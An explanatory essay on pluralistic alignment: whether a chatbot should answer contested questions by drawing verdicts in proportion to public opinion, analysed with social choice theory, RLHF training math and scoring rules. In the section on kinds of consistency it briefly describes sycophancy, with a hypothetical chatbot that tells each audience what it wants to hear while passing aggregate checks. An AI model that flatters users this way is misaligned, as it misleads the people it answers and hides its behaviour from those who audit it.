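# Drawing an AI's answers to contested questions at random from public opinion, and the cost to trust

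## What it means to draw an answer from a population's opinions

Pluralistic alignment is the area of AI research that studies how a system should behave when its users disagree. One proposal is that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, should give each answer to a contested question in proportion to the share of some group that holds it. Suppose 70% of a town's residents support a ban on private fireworks and 30% oppose it. A chatbot that follows the proposal would answer in favor of the ban in 70% of its replies and against it in 30%.

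A dog owner, a fireworks seller and a visitor from abroad who ask the question all face the same odds, but they may get different verdicts. Suppose the system uses per-response sampling, meaning that it makes a fresh, independent draw every time someone asks. If Ana and Ben send the identical question, the probability that Ana gets yes and Ben gets no is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reverse is equally likely, so their verdicts conflict with probability 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. The repeat agreement, meaning the probability that two identical queries get the same verdict, is the remaining 0.58.

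How often two answers to the same question conflict depends on how evenly opinion splits. The probability of conflict is one minus the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.18 for a 90/10 split and 0.5 for a 50/50 split. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a hypothetical question about car-free streets on which opinion divides 50/30/20. Two answers to it would conflict with probability 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. When no answer has the support of half the population, conflict is more likely than agreement. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports no clear majority in 56.8% of the test pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results.

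The residents in the example are the reference population, the group whose spread of opinion the model should reproduce. If the model picks a yes at random and gives it as its own answer, that yes is a drawn verdict. The model could instead report that 70% of residents favour a ban, which is a stated share, or put the probability that a ban would reduce injuries at 80%, which is a stated credence. Neither requires a draw, and Ana and Ben could both receive the same share or credence.

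### From probabilities to a single reply

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model uses the longer text to compute the next step. If the reply to the fireworks question opens with yes or no, a single pick can decide the answer. If the model reasons at length first, as many current systems do, the answer depends on many picks, and the probability of a yes is the combined probability of all the texts that end in yes.

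A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are, so it can change how often a minority view appears even when nobody's opinion has changed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defined it for developers as the "amount of randomness injected into the response". The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For a one-token answer, the town's 70/30 split is unchanged at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84/16. As T approaches 0, the model comes to pick the most likely answer every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, and the opinion of 30% of the town disappears from the replies.

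Developers can't always get a repeatable verdict by lowering the temperature. The same Anthropic reference warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. Newer models restrict the setting further. *Claude Fable 5*, a model card from Amazon's cloud business AWS, allows developers only to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit it. Anyone who wants one fixed verdict from such a model has to get it another way, for instance by storing the first reply and reusing it.

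All this assumes that the model's probabilities resemble public opinion, which is doubtful. According to earlier work cited in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), those probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, while percentages that a model writes out in words come closer to public opinion.

### Three definitions of pluralism

The idea of matching a population's frequencies is one of three that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, defined for models serving people with different values. They call a model distributionally pluralistic, with respect to a reference population, if for a given prompt it is as likely to provide each response as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

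P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer, g the reference group, and M and H stand for model and humans. One measure of the shortfall is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The chatbot that answers yes to 70% of queries about fireworks scores 0. A chatbot that always answers yes scores ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, although it agrees with most of the town.

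Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public treats as acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic reply contains all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On fireworks, the reply would give the case for a ban (injuries, terrified animals) and the case against (custom, personal freedom), and Ana and Ben could both receive the same reply.

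A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. It might favour the ban if told to put animal welfare first and oppose it if told to put personal liberty first. Two users can also get opposite verdicts from this model, but they can see that the difference comes from their instructions. When verdicts are drawn at random, two users who give identical instructions can get opposite verdicts by chance.

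Sorensen and colleagues intended steerable pluralism for customisation and distributional pluralism for modelling the views of a population. Their examples of the second use are simulated societies, pilot runs of surveys, survey design and the study of the internet as a cultural artefact. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) likewise take the definition to mean that the varied answers reflect the population in aggregate, which matters most when researchers simulate people for social science. A pollster who rehearses a questionnaire on a thousand simulated residents wants about 300 of them to oppose the ban. No single reply matters much, but a simulation in which every resident held the majority view would be useless.

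Sorensen and colleagues proposed Overton pluralism for advice because models often advised people in an opinionated way, or confidently but inconsistently, and this advice affected users' own judgments. They thought a reply with several answers would encourage deliberation. Such a reply can create false balance by making a fringe view look as strong as a mainstream one, so they suggested that the model might also report how much support or certainty each answer has. For the fireworks question, the model would add that opinion is split 70 to 30.

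The paper also warns that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and gives customer support as a setting where distributional pluralism may not be wanted. The uses it lists do not include giving one randomly drawn answer to a person who wants advice. That practice might be defensible on other grounds, but the definition of distributional pluralism alone does not justify it.

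They added that Overton and distributional pluralism may be at odds in a single model. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) illustrate the conflict in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They put 434 short questions on controversial topics to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and took five replies to each. They compared the raw model, which only continues text, with the version Meta had trained to act as an assistant, and had GPT-4 sort the replies into yes, no, both and other. Most of the raw model's replies took one side. Most of the assistant's replies gave both, and its five replies to a question resembled each other more. Llama 2 is old, and the result is weak evidence of how current systems behave. But the trade-off follows from the definitions, because a model that always sets out both sides never answers with a bare yes, and so cannot answer yes 70% of the time.

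### Whose opinions set the odds

A model that matches the frequencies of a population's opinions must match the harmful ones too. If 63% of a town answer yes to a question, 27% answer no and 10% recommend assaulting whoever disagrees, the model recommends assault in one reply out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues name this as a limit of distributional pluralism, since common answers come up often even when they are harmful, and suggest drawing only from reasonable answers. Removing the violent answer and rescaling gives 70% yes and 30% no. The model's answers are then at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the town's, and whoever decided what counts as reasonable has partly determined the probabilities.

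Someone must also choose the reference population, and Sorensen and colleagues saw no obvious candidate for a general chatbot. If 70% of the town favours the ban but most of the country opposes it, switching from the town to the country changes the likely answer from yes to no. For many open-ended questions, nobody has measured how often people give each answer, so the AI has no frequencies to match.

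Even when the population is agreed on, a model can match its overall opinions and misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size in which 80% and 20% of people prefer option A. A model that reverses them, giving A to the 80% group with probability 0.2 and to the 20% group with probability 0.8, still matches the overall 50/50 split. Its total variation distance is 0 for the population and 0.6 for each group. A model that gives every audience the same 50/50 odds avoids the reversal but is still 0.3 away from each group, because the same odds cannot match groups that differ.

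Answering yes with probability 0.7 amounts to picking one resident at random and repeating that resident's opinion, a rule social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Every resident has the same chance of being picked, so in the fireworks case a burns surgeon, a man whose shop depends on New Year sales and a resident who has never thought about the issue would count equally. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object to treating populations as "flat aggregates of individuals". Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, they describe a population as a structure of positions with unequal authority, expertise and power. Survey results reflect those inequalities, so a model that copies the results may also copy old exclusions. The results also change with time and context.

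Ratto and colleagues would weight positions by expertise and fairness as well as prevalence, and show users which groups went into an answer. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise identify the legitimate parties to a disagreement by how a decision affects them or what responsibility they bear for it. The objection to a plain head count is fair, but an outsider can compare a head count with a survey, whereas someone has to choose the weights for expertise and fairness. Ratto and colleagues themselves call such decisions policy choices, and they have not yet built or tested their design. Reweighting also does not remove the problem of chance if the system still draws its verdict at random. If the weights turned 70/30 into 80/20, Ana and Ben would still get opposite verdicts with probability 0.32.

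### Kinds of consistency and kinds of reliance

An AI system can be consistent in several senses, and a verdict drawn at random from public opinion does well on some of them and badly on others.

Consistency across audiences means that the probability of each answer does not depend on who is asking. Per-response sampling from one fixed distribution guarantees this. Many chatbots lack this consistency because they shift their answers towards views the user has expressed, which is called sycophancy and which Leibo and colleagues also discuss. Consistency across repetitions means that the same question gets the same verdict each time, and repeat agreement measures it.

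A chatbot can match a population's opinions and answer each user consistently, yet still give different audiences opposite answers. For example, a flattering chatbot might tell every supporter of the ban yes and every opponent no. Each user who asks again gets the same reply, so repeat agreement for any one user is 1. If its users mirror the town, 70% of its replies are yes and its total variation distance from the town is 0. It looks better on these two figures than the chatbot that draws at random, and only a comparison of the replies that different audiences receive would reveal the flattery.

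Random draws can also produce inconsistent answers to linked questions. Suppose 90% of residents would ban fireworks after midnight, including the 70% who want a total ban. A model that draws its answers to the two questions independently will endorse the total ban and reject the midnight ban with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, although no resident holds both views. Distributional pluralism does not rule this out, because Sorensen and colleagues define it for one prompt at a time. Within a single conversation, the model computes the later answer from text that includes the earlier one, which may keep the two consistent, but nothing does this across separate conversations.

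How much these failures matter depends on who relies on the system and for what. A resident who reads a yes and signs the petition relies on one reply. A checker, such as a regulator or a journalist who assures the public that the chatbot reflects the town, relies on the pattern over many replies. The checker expects about 700 yeses in a thousand queries and hopes to find the same variation that troubles the resident. A system that satisfies the checker may therefore still fail the resident. Wu and Bodhwani, in separating pluralism from personalisation, point out that population-level calibration does not guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user.

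The trust cost of a drawn verdict is the reliance people lose because the answer could have been different. It includes both the reliance they would be justified in placing on the answer and the reliance they actually place on it, and one can fall without the other. For example, Ana doesn't know her answer was drawn at random, so she may trust it completely until she compares it with Ben's.

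## Social choice theory: the case for choosing by lot

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Most voting rules take everyone's ranking of the options and return a winner. A randomised rule returns a lottery, which gives each option a probability, and a random draw then picks the winner. A chatbot that answers yes 70% of the time when asked about the fireworks ban follows a randomised rule, so theorems about lotteries are relevant to it.

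A lottery can treat people and options equally when a fixed choice cannot. If two friends want to see different films, choosing either film favours one of them, but a coin toss favours neither. The same problem arises when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks red above green above blue, another green above blue above red, and a third blue above red above green. Two of the three prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red. Whichever colour a fixed rule picks, two voters would prefer the same other colour. Giving each colour a one-third chance treats the voters and the colours equally.

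Lotteries also help against tactical voting. Suppose a town must choose between a ban on fireworks, licences for organised displays, and no restrictions, and the option with the most first-choice votes wins. A resident who likes licences best but expects them to come last does better to vote for whichever of the other two she dislikes less. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting her preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that strategyproof rules are very rare. As *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) restates their theorem, if there are at least three options, each of which can win, and the rule uses no randomness, then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her way.

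### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

In 1977 Gibbard studied voting rules that may use chance. Under such a rule, a voter compares lotteries over the options, so strategyproofness needs a more careful definition. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) defines a rule as strategyproof if no voter can raise her expected utility by lying, for any utilities that fit her ranking of the options.

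Random dictatorship passes this test. The rule picks one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and returns that voter's favourite option. Your vote matters only if the rule picks you, and you then get the option you named, so you do best by naming your favourite.

Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship if three conditions hold: there are at least three options, every voter ranks them without ties, and the rule is ex post efficient, meaning that it never selects an option that everyone ranks below some other option. As Brandl (2015) points out in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, the only random dictatorship that treats all voters equally is the uniform one, which picks each of n voters with probability 1/n.

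On a single question, a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer with the same probability as a uniform random dictatorship. The dictatorship picks each of the n members of the reference population with probability 1/n and gives that person's favourite answer. If everyone has one favourite, the probability of answer y is therefore the share of the population that favours y. The model does not need to contain a list of residents or pick one of them, since only the probabilities matter.

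In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) describe even a language model with no training on people's preferences as a rough random dictatorship. Such a model imitates the text it learned from, so the voters are the people who wrote that text, a population nobody chose, and someone who wrote ten times as much has in effect ten times the chance of being picked.

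Gibbard's theorem is the best-known argument for choosing in proportion to support, but it does not apply to yes-or-no questions. With two options, majority voting is already strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help that option. The theorem therefore gives no reason to answer the question about the fireworks ban by lot.

The theorem does apply with three or more options, but random dictatorship then has a serious weakness, which is that it cannot compromise. Suppose 40% of the town ranks a ban first, licences second and no restrictions last, another 40% has the reverse ranking, and the remaining 20% puts licences first. Licences beat each alternative by 60 to 40, which makes them the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. Random dictatorship picks licences only 20% of the time, because it ignores everything below each voter's first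 choice.

Brandt and colleagues asked how much better a strategyproof rule could do if it could occasionally select universally disliked options. They found that with m options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. One rule that reaches this limit gives each option a probability proportional to the number of head-to-head contests it wins, counting ties as half. In the town, it would choose licences two-thirds of the time. But a strategyproof rule that rarely selects universally disliked options has to be close to a random dictatorship. With four options, a rule that never gives such an option more than a 5% chance must let a random dictatorship decide at least 80% of the time.

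Weakening the definition of strategyproofness does not help much either. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) considers rules that deter lying only among voters with certain utilities. If those voters are nearly indifferent between their top two options, no ex post efficient rule of this kind can be much more decisive than the uniform random dictatorship. Ties in a voter's ranking are easier to handle. Brandl describes an extension of random dictatorship that puts the voters in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the remaining options to her favourites. A resident who has no view on fireworks leaves the decision to the next person, and the rule is still strategyproof and efficient.

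The usefulness of strategyproofness for a chatbot depends on where its odds for each answer come from. If a developer announced a survey whose results would set the odds, residents would have a motive to answer tactically, and random dictatorship would remove that motive. People who answered an existing survey conducted for other purposes had no such motive. Strategyproofness also does not protect against a campaign that submits thousands of false responses, because random dictatorship counts each one as a voter.

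### Maximal lotteries and the colour example

A maximal lottery is a randomised rule that uses whole rankings, and it often gives a different result from random dictatorship. For any two options a and b, let N(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b. The majority margin is M(a, b) = N(a, b) − N(b, a). Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five voters. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The margins are:

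| | against red | against green | against blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | +5 | −1 |
| green | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| blue | +1 | +1 | 0 |

To compare two lotteries p and q, draw one option from each, look up the margin between them, and average over all the possible draws. This gives the expected margin of p over q,

Σ p(a) M(a, b) q(b), summed over all a and b.

A lottery is maximal if its expected margin is zero or more against every other lottery. In the colour example, the maximal lottery gives blue every time, since the row for blue contains no negative number. Random dictatorship, which gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, is not maximal because its expected margin against a lottery that always gives blue is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.4.

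The usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences would favour red. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out a theorem that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every reply, the reward model ranks replies exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. With three options, Borda gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. Red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, blue gets 3 × 2 = 6 and green gets 2 × 1 = 2, so red wins although three of the five voters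 rank blue first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. The model named red almost every time after standard training, and blue almost every time after training with a method that approximates the maximal lottery. When they removed green from the options, the model with standard training switched to blue. Green was nobody's favourite, but including it had made red win, because all five voters prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green. The experiment used one prompt and invented voters, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real opinions are distributed this way.

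A maximal lottery randomises only where no option beats all the others, so it does not give every view its share of the replies, though the paper's title might suggest that it does. As Halpern and colleagues note, when a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. On a yes-or-no question, the majority answer is the Condorcet winner unless there is an exact tie, so the chatbot would support the fireworks ban every time and the 30% who oppose it would never hear their answer.

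Even then, the maximal lottery's odds need not match the shares of first choices. Suppose 40 voters rank red, green, blue, another 35 rank green, blue, red, and the remaining 25 rank blue, red, green. Red beats green by 30 votes, green beats blue by 50, and blue beats red by 20. The maximal lottery gives red a 50% chance, blue 30% and green 20%, even though green has more first-choice supporters than blue. In the symmetrical three-voter circle, the maximal lottery and a draw from first choices give the same odds. The training method that approximates the maximal lottery produced each colour about a third of the time in that case, while standard training produced green in every reply.

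For open-ended replies, there is rarely one text that a majority prefers to every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore refer to the Smith set, the smallest group of options each of which beats every option outside the group in a majority vote. If most people prefer any competent reply in favour of the ban to any reply against it, all the replies in the Smith set will favour the ban. A maximal lottery could then give users differently worded replies, but all of them would favour the ban.

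Maximal lotteries can also be defended on welfare grounds. Comparisons show which reply people prefer but not how strongly, so any rule based on them can miss the reply with the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues measure the worst case of this loss as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. When labellers choose very consistently, the worst-case ratio for a maximal lottery can be about half the lowest that plain reward maximisation can guarantee, and no rule using the same data can guarantee a lower one. However, maximal lotteries can be manipulated, because a rule that always selects a Condorcet winner cannot be strategyproof, as Brandt and colleagues show. Someone who wants both majority rule and honest reporting has to give up part of one of them. Neither the welfare argument nor the majority argument leads to proportional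 odds.

### Training a model to match choice probabilities

A developer who wants proportional odds anyway can build them into the training. The method, called preference matching, comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about how scores relate to choices. If two replies have rewards r₁ and r₂, a labeller prefers reply 1 with probability

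e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Suppose 51% of labellers prefer reply 1 and 49% prefer reply 2. Their rewards then differ by only ln(51/49), or 0.04. But a chatbot that maximises expected reward gives reply 1 every time, since any probability on reply 2 lowers the average. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for this disappearance of minority preferences, and they cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models often put more than 99% of the probability on the dominant opinion.

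The remedy is to reward the chatbot for spreading its answers out. Let π(y) be the probability that the chatbot gives reply y. Developers choose π to maximise

Σ π(y) [r(y) − ln π(y)].

The sum of −π(y) ln π(y) is the entropy of the distribution, which is 0 if one reply has all the probability and highest if all replies are equally likely. At the maximum, the derivative for each reply equals the same constant, because the probabilities must sum to 1. This gives r(y) − ln π(y) − 1 = constant, so π(y) is proportional to e^r(y). With two replies, π(y) equals the probability that a labeller chooses y.

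The entropy term must have a weight of exactly one. With a weight of w, the solution is proportional to e^(r(y)/w), so w acts like the temperature setting. A weight below one exaggerates the majority, and a weight of two flattens a 70/30 split to about 60/40.

Standard RLHF includes a penalty that limits how far the chatbot moves from the model as it was before this stage of training, but that earlier model has biases of its own. Suppose it said yes 90% of the time and labellers split 70/30 in favour of yes. With the penalty at weight one, the new probabilities of yes and no are proportional to 0.9 × 0.7 and 0.1 × 0.3, or about 95% and 5%. Training made the model more certain even though labellers were less sure than it was. Xiao and colleagues prove that training with this standard penalty does not in general make a model's answers match people's preferences.

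The entropy term caused trouble at first because it spread probability over all possible strings of tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. On one small model, OPT-1.3B, a measure of how unnatural the text is rose from about 7 under standard training to more than 2,300. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the matching to meaningful replies. After that, the gap between the trained model's odds and the reward model's was 41% smaller than under standard training for OPT-1.3B, and 29% smaller for Llama-2-7B. Both models are old, and the gap measures distance from the reward model, not from the public.

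Matching the reward model can also differ from matching first choices when there are more than two options. If developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to the five colour voters, with every pair compared equally often, preference matching gives red about 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. Random dictatorship gives red 40%, blue 60% and green 0%. The scores distort the voters' rankings because the rankings do not fit the model's assumption. Green therefore keeps a chance of being chosen, although everyone prefers red to green. Preference matching gives each reply the probability that people would choose it only to the extent that the scores describe how people choose. A labeller's choice between two replies may depend on their clarity or politeness as well as on the verdict.

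### Standard training as a draw among labellers

A result from August 2026 suggests that ordinary RLHF may already resemble a draw among labellers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare a trained model with a procedure that picks one of each query's labellers at random and gives the reply that labeller chooses. They prove that the two have the same expected impact under certain conditions.

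Each query z in their setting is a choice between two replies. Features such as length or tone describe each reply, and α_z is the difference between the two sets of features. Every person's utility must be linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the features. The queries in training must have the same distribution as the queries in use. Developers must pool all the labels without regard to who gave them and fit one set of parameters θ, and the model must then answer at random according to the fitted choice probabilities. The model's impact is

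ψ = E[α_z (p_z − ½)],

where p_z is the probability that it gives the first reply to query z, and E is the average over queries. The impact measures how far the model tilts the outcomes people receive, compared with a coin toss. A person's expected welfare depends on the model only through ψ.

The proof starts from the fact that, once training has converged, the average of α_z (μ_z − p_z) is zero, where μ_z is the share of labels favouring the first reply. Replacing p_z with μ_z therefore leaves the average impact unchanged, and μ_z is the probability that a randomly picked labeller chooses the first reply.

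The equality holds on average over queries, but the odds on a particular query can be wrong. Suppose two questions have the same feature difference and come up equally often, but different people labelled them, and 90% said yes to one and 50% to the other. The fitted model answers yes to both with probability 0.7. The total impact equals that of sampling a labeller, but on each question the model's distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the labellers'. So the result does not imply that an RLHF model is distributionally pluralistic.

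It is also consistent with the colour experiment. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their model to maximise the learned reward with no penalty for drifting, so the model chose red almost every time even though red's lead was small. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume a model that samples from the fitted probabilities. The equivalence fails if a developer optimises the reward harder or if a setting always selects the most likely reply.

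If labellers always choose the reply they like better, and each labeller has the same weight on every query, the trained model has the expected impact of a random dictatorship and is strategyproof. If labellers choose with some randomness, as people do, strategyproofness fails, because a labeller gains by exaggerating how strong her preferences are. With linear utilities, random dictatorship also loses the special status it has in Gibbard's theorem. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that any rule that settles each query by a vote is strategyproof, provided that extra support never hurts a reply and a unanimously supported reply always wins. A plain majority vote on each query meets these conditions, so a developer can discourage lying without drawing lots.

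Random dictatorship can also greatly reduce welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case it achieves almost none of the gain over a coin toss that a model maximising total utility would achieve. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans weakly the other way. They also show that the loss is at most the width of the set of achievable impacts multiplied by the average distance between individual preferences and the overall average, so the loss is small if people largely agree.

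On real data, the losses were substantial but limited. Random dictatorship lost 15.7% of the achievable welfare in choices about who should receive a kidney, 26.0% in choices between chatbot replies, 31.0% in choices about where to send donated food and 41.8% in trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one group or another. The losses rose as majorities got thinner. The average gap between majority and minority was 66 percentage points for kidneys and 41 for trolley problems. In return, when choices were nearly deterministic, welfare varied less from person to person than under the other methods.

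If all residents in the fireworks question care equally and each wants a reply that agrees with them, a chatbot that always says yes satisfies 70% of them. One that draws its verdict satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, and a coin toss satisfies 50%. The draw therefore loses 12 of the 20 percentage points that always saying yes gains over a coin toss. The 58% equals the repeat agreement because both are the probability that two randomly picked residents agree.

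### Where to make the draw

All these guarantees concern probabilities and expected outcomes, so they don't settle how often the system should draw. It could make a fresh draw for every reply, draw once for each user and store the result, or draw once and give everyone the same verdict. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that under random dictatorship, picking one person to govern every reply has the same expected impact as picking a new person for each query. Gibbard's conditions do not distinguish between the options either, because a voter who considers lying looks only at the odds.

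For the 70/30 question, and with independent draws for different users, the options compare as follows:

| | Draw for each reply | Draw for each user | One draw for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana gets a yes, before any draw | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that Ana gets the same verdict if she asks twice | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Ana and Ben get the same verdict | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 |
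| Yeses if 1,000 users ask once each | about 700 | about 700 | 1,000 or 0 |
| Expected share of residents whose reply matches their view | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The last row doesn't show how the risks differ. If every resident asks once and the system draws separately for each, close to 58% will get a reply they agree with. With one draw for everyone, the share is 70% if the draw comes out yes and 30% if it comes out no, which also averages to 58%. Someone who cares only about the average will be indifferent, but a town that wants to avoid a 30% chance of giving most residents an answer they reject will prefer separate draws.

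People may also care whether they get the same answer as others. If Ana and Ben have to write a joint letter to the council, conflicting advice harms them in a way it wouldn't if each were writing alone. The model of Wojtowicz and colleagues excludes such effects because it adds up the utility of each reply separately. Where coordination matters, one draw for everyone can be better than separate draws, even though each person's odds are the same.

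If one draw sets the chatbot's answer for everyone, the procedure is distributionally pluralistic only before the draw, when each answer's chance of being chosen exactly matches its share of opinion in the town. After the draw, the chatbot gives everyone the same answer and is no more pluralistic than one whose developer told it what to say. For its replies to reflect the variety of opinion, the system needs separate draws for different users or replies.

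Developers must also decide whether the system draws an answer or a person. Separate draws for each question can combine views that no resident holds together, as with the total ban and the midnight ban. The chatbot can avoid this by picking one resident for each user and answering every question as that resident would, but this requires data that link each resident's answers across questions. Halpern and colleagues describe a workable substitute. Developers train a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's, each of which produces a coherent chatbot, and the system samples one of them. The drawback is that Ana would then hear a single outlook on every subject, whereas separate draws would expose her to several.

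Per-response sampling also allows a form of manipulation that Gibbard's theorem does not cover. A user who wants to hear that the ban is a bad idea can keep asking until the AI says so. If each reply has a 30% chance of being a no, she will need 3.3 attempts on average and has an 83% chance of getting a no within five. She can then quote that reply and discard the rest. Storing one draw for each user prevents this unless she opens a second account, and using a single draw for everyone prevents it altogether.

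## Statistics and epistemology: what a drawn verdict tells the user

A reply to a contested question can convey the share of people who hold a view, the speaker's credence in it (how probable she thinks it is), or a verdict. These can differ widely. Suppose a fire destroyed the town's boathouse on New Year's Eve, and 70% of residents believe that a stray rocket started it. Investigators found signs of faulty wiring but could not be sure. A speaker who has read their findings might give the rocket a probability of 20%. If she had to give a verdict, she would say the rocket did not start the fire.

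A chatbot that draws its verdict from local opinion blames the rocket in 70% of its replies. If the investigators later proved that the wiring was at fault, it would still blame the rocket just as often until residents changed their minds. If everyone agreed on an answer despite thin evidence, the chatbot would give that answer every time. Sampling from opinion therefore doesn't express uncertainty about the truth. To do that, the chatbot would have to draw from its own credence, and stating that credence would be more useful.

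Public opinion can still be evidence. If 20 residents studied the fire independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and split 14 to 6 for the rocket, their votes would multiply the odds on the rocket by (0.6/0.4)⁸, or about 26. If the 14 had all read the same rumour online, their agreement would be only slightly stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Turning a share of opinion into a credence requires judging how people came to their views, which a random draw doesn't do.

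### What one draw reveals about the share

If Ana knows that the chatbot draws its answers at random from the town's opinions, she can treat a yes to the fireworks ban as a poll of one resident. Let s be the share of residents who favour the ban, and suppose she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of s from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This prior has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29.

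The probability of drawing a yes is s, so by Bayes' rule her new probability density is proportional to s, and normalizing it gives 2s. The new mean is the integral of 2s², which is 2/3, and the variance is 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18. Her estimate has moved from 0.50 to 0.67, but the standard deviation has fallen only to 0.24. The central 95% of her distribution runs from 16% to 99%, and she should still give a one-in-four chance that most residents oppose the ban.

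Information theory gives the same result in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Before the draw, Ana thinks yes and no equally likely, so her uncertainty about the reply is one bit. Someone who already knew s would still be uncertain about the reply by

h(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

which averages 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, over the uniform prior. The difference of 0.28 bits is what one reply reveals about s on average. An accurate share, stated to the nearest percentage point, conveys about 6.7 bits.

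If Ana doesn't know about the draw, she will probably take the yes as a judgement on the merits, but it may be no evidence at all about the cause of the boathouse fire. A reply is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If 70% of residents would blame a rocket whatever had caused the fire, the chatbot says yes with probability 0.7 whether or not a rocket caused it, so Ana should be as unsure about the cause as she was before she asked.

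### Scoring answers when the truth comes out

For questions that eventually get an answer, forecasters measure the quality of a stated probability with a scoring rule. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while its rival Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

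Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster states q. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right comes from uncertainty about the outcome, which she cannot avoid. The second is zero only if she states q = p, so she cannot improve her expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only the honest forecast has the best expected score. According to Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier showed in 1950 that nobody can game the quadratic score on yes-or-no outcomes.

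A bare yes counts as a forecast of 1 and a bare no as a forecast of 0. If the chatbot says yes with probability d, independently of the outcome, its expected score is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p(1 − p) + (d − p)² + d(1 − d).

This is the score for stating d as a probability, plus the variance of the draw, d(1 − d). When d equals p, the total is 2p(1 − p), twice the score for stating p.

The table compares two cases. In the first, the council has a 70% chance of passing the ban, and 70% of residents expect it to pass. In the second, there is a 20% probability that the rocket caused the boathouse fire, and we assume the truth eventually comes out.

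| Reply | Expected Brier score, council vote | Expected Brier score, boathouse fire |
|---|---|---|
| States the probability | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| States 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always gives the likelier answer | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| States the share as if it were a probability | 0.21 | 0.41 |
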